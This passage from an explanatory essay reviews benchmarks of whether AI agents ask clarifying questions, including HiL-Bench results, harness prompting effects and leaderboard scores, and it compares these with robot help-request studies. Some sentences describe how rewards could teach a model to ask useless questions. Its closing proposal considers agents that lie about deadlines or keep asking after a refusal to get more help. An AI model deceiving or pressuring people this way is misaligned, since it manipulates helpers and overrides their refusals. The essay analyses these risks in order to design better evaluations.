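These rewards make questions cheap. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one is worth 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end. A question therefore pays off on average if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a blocker:

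0.55 × p − 0.1 × (1 − p) > 0, so p > 0.15

A model trained this way could learn to ask questions that are useless five times out of six. In practice, precision improved as well as recall. The version of the paper on Scale's website, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues' *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, shows these results on tasks the model had not practised:

| | Ask-F1 before | Ask-F1 after | Pass@3 before | Pass@3 after |
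|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database tasks | 18% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
| Software tasks | 4% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

Training on one type of task also helped with the other. A model trained only on software reached an Ask-F1 of 30% on databases, and one trained only on databases reached 12% on software. The researchers conclude that the model learned a general skill rather than rules about databases. That fits the results, but both types of task came from the same benchmark, with the same simulated person and a blocker in every task. The model may have partly learned that asking questions helps in tests built this way. Each test set also had only 30 tasks, so the rise in pass@3 on databases amounts to about four tasks.

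### Telling an agent to ask

People usually use a model through a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and standing instructions. In May 2026, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (*HiL-Dynamics*, 2026) used HiL-Bench tasks to test several harnesses, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5.

With their normal settings, the agents hardly asked anything. Some harnesses discouraged or blocked questions after the planning stage, which is when most HiL-Bench blockers appear. The researchers then added a separate tool for asking and detailed instructions about when and how to ask. Codex's pass@3 rose from 7% to 53%, but Claude Code's rose only from 3% to 15%.

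Different wording worked for Codex and Claude Code. Warnings such as "you will fail this task if you do not ask" raised Codex's average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. With similar wording, Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions on average and reached 12%. It responded better when the researchers told it that answers implied by the existing code were not good enough, which improved its pass@3 by 22% in relative terms, or at most a few percentage points.

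The researchers changed the tools as well as the instructions, so the wording may not explain the whole jump from 7% to 53%. The result still shows that a low score can come from the harness as much as from the model. A company that tests a model in one harness and sells it in another can't assume that it will ask equally often in both.

Telling an agent to ask is also almost always right on HiL-Bench, because every task has at least three blockers, whereas ordinary tasks often have none. *PersonaCUABench* tested GPT-6 Astra with a requirement to ask at least one question on every task. In the largest group, which had 152 cases, the average number of steps rose from 37 to 50, while the average completion score went from 0.58 to 0.55. None of the four groups showed a clear gain. A user who pastes a strict instruction to ask into every project may therefore get slower work and no better results.

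### The current standing

Newer models do much better on HiL-Bench. On 5 December 2026, these were some of the scores on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.3 |
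| GPT-5.4 | 9.7 |

The scores are almost certainly pass@3, not Ask-F1. Most correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300 (79.67% is 239 tasks), and GPT-5.4's score is close to its 9.3% average pass@3 in the paper but far below its Ask-F1. The leaders' margins of error are more than four points either way, so their order is uncertain.

The text beside the list is out of date. It still has Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model, with 24%, while the list gives the same model 38.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro has also risen, from about 20% to 35.3%, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex have hardly changed. Scale Labs doesn't explain the differences. It may have rerun some models with different settings or changed the scoring, so it would be wrong to report a rise from 24% to 77.3%. It is safer to compare models within the current list, where Claude Fable 5.2 solves about twice as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.6.

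This is a large improvement. Muse Wonder, which has to ask, now does about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the paper when it was given every answer. Progress has been uneven, though, as Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower than Claude Opus 4.7.

To reach these scores, the leading models must have resolved every blocker in most tasks in at least one attempt. The leaderboard gives only one score per model, so it doesn't show how many needless questions each model asks. Also, 200 of the 300 tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them. A separate score for the 100 private tasks would help settle whether they did.

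### What other benchmarks add

HiL-Bench doesn't test whether an agent can recognise that it has everything it needs. *LHAW* does, because some of its 285 incomplete tasks are ones that agents can solve anyway. Its designers started with tasks that agents could solve, or at least make good progress on, then removed or blurred a detail and ran the agents again several times:

| Result without the detail | What the agent should do |
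|---|---|
| Every attempt fails, with differing results | Ask |
| Some attempts succeed | Proceed |
| Every attempt succeeds | Proceed |

The middle row is doubtful because an agent that succeeds in one attempt out of three may be guessing, and a short question could raise its chance of success considerably. Marking "proceed" as correct there brings back the problem of lucky guesses. *LHAW* also reports how often agents ask and how much pass@3 rises per question, which roughly indicates whether the questions were worthwhile.

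*iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a phone and have a record of what the user did before. Some details missing from the user's request are in that record, and only the user knows the others. An agent ordering lunch might learn from past orders that the user is vegetarian, but it has to ask how many guests are coming. Without special instructions, the best agent found only 44.3% of the details it had to ask for. *iPrefBench* dates from October 2026, so the high scores on HiL-Bench don't mean that current agents ask well everywhere.

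An agent can also ask the right question and then fail to use the answer. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) uses two scores to measure this in agents that search for information. Both cover only the points in a task where the agent asked something. The first is the share of those points at which it asked the right question, and the second is the share at which it also made progress afterward. If an agent asks at ten points, asks the right question at six and makes progress after four of those, it scores 60% and 40%. The gap between the scores shows that the agent has some trouble using replies. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* adds a measure of the work an agent wastes before an answer arrives.

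Two benchmarks from 2025 cover simpler forms of the problem. QuestBench (Li, Kim and Wang) tests whether a model can choose the right question when a reasoning problem lacks information, and UserBench (Qian, Liu and colleagues) has agents work with a simulated user over several turns. Trinh and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for making the gaps visible from the start and for not penalising extra questions.

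### What robot studies measure

Robotics researchers usually measure what happens to the people who are asked. The most common measure is the help rate, which depends on whether the researcher counts people or errands. Suppose a robot asks up to four people during each errand and each person has a 25% chance of helping. The help rate is 25% per person but 68% per errand. The second figure is more useful to the robot's operator, but it doesn't show how many people had to stop and refuse.

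Average waiting times can mislead if they leave out failures, as they did in the Hannover search tests. A study should also measure how long the helper spends helping, since a robot may wait ten minutes for someone who then helps in five seconds.

Researchers can measure workload with a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they did. This suits a nurse who loads a robot all day, but makes little sense for a passer-by who presses a lift button, since filling in the form would take longer than helping.

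The help rate doesn't measure annoyance, which can build up even when people help every time, as in the Lego experiment. Interviews after a street study probably miss the most annoyed people, because they mostly reach people who were willing to stop.

Willingness to help again is perhaps the most useful measure for a robot that stays in one building. The survey about CoBot only asked people to predict whether they would help again. A better test would be to have the robot ask the same people again a week later and count how many agree.

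Software researchers could borrow these measures. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) includes a survey that asks people whether a customer-service agent asked too few questions, too many or about the right number, and how much effort it took to answer them. Ask-F1 doesn't measure that effort. Ratings of the number of questions are harder to interpret, because users may be happy with an agent that asked nothing if they haven't yet discovered that it guessed.

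### What each approach leaves out

The simulated person in HiL-Bench is never busy, wrong or unwilling, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent avoids interrupting at a bad moment or checks the answers it gets. An agent that believed anything anyone told it could get a perfect score. The score also doesn't depend on whether the agent is polite or honest about why it is asking.

HiL-Bench's simulation may reject a question as too broad when a helpful colleague would answer it. For example, if an agent asks, "Is there anything I should know about how we count pit stops?", a colleague would mention the time limit. An agent trained on HiL-Bench could learn to ask narrow questions even when an open one would save the user time.

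Robot studies involve real people but usually far fewer cases. The Florida experiment tested each wording on only 15 people, so the true help rate for the polite request could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 75%. People may also help more when a robot is new to them, as CoBot's first weeks suggest.

Robot studies seldom count needless requests, which is the larger omission. In most experiments on wording, researchers arrange for the robot to need help in every trial. They can learn how people respond to a request, but not whether the robot would have asked at the right time. The online game with 1,260 requests recorded how often people declined or ignored the robot, but an unsuccessful request isn't necessarily needless. The robot may have needed help and asked somebody who was busy.

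### A joint test

A better test would combine the controlled tasks of software benchmarks with real helpers. Researchers could run it in an office with a robot that delivers parcels and a software agent that handles the orders. Only some errands would require help, and the agent would have to tell which. The researchers would identify these beforehand by having the agent try each errand several times with nobody to ask. Unlike *LHAW*, they would count an errand as needing help if the agent succeeded only occasionally.

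Suppose there are 100 errands and 40 need help. For simplicity, every request gets help, and an errand that needs help fails if the agent doesn't ask:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked when help was needed | 38 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Asked when help was not needed | 30 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Errands completed | 98 | 92 |
| Total requests | 68 | 36 |
| Precision | 56% | 89% |
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
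| F1 | 70% | 84% |

Agent A completes more errands, but Agent B has the higher F1. A makes 32 extra requests to complete six extra deliveries. That may be worthwhile if the parcels contain medicine, but probably not if they contain printouts. The researchers should publish the counts as well as the scores, so that readers can decide for themselves how much each interruption matters.

Some of the helpers would be actors with instructions to be busy, give a wrong answer or refuse. The researchers could then measure how often the agent checks a wrong answer before acting on it, and whether it follows an instruction from somebody with no authority over the errand. Actors can't show how annoying the requests are, so the test also needs ordinary office workers who have agreed to take part but don't know when the robot will come. For each request, the researchers would record:

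- whether the agent needed help, and whether the person could provide it
- how long the agent waited, and how much time each person lost, including those who refused
- whether the help solved the problem, and whether the agent noticed if it didn't
- how disruptive the person found the request, and whether they agreed to another one a week later
- whether each factual statement in the request was true
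- what the agent did after a refusal

The researchers would check truthfulness by comparing the agent's statements, such as "I'm late", with its records. A true statement can still mislead, so they could also tell helpers afterwards how and why the agent had asked, then ask whether the helpers would still have agreed. Some people will say yes to be polite, so comparing answers across different versions of a request is more informative than the percentage who say yes to one version.

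It is easier to observe whether an agent respects a refusal. After someone says no, the researchers can count any further requests to that person for the same errand and time how long the robot takes to move out of the person's way. They should also test how the agent responds to silence and "I don't know", which it might treat as permission to keep asking.

Researchers should not average truthfulness and respect for refusal with the other measures. A robot that lies about its deadline or keeps asking after a refusal may get more help and finish more errands, so its higher success rate could cancel out the penalty. Researchers could instead set limits on false statements and on repeated requests after a refusal, and compare success rates only among agents that stay within them.
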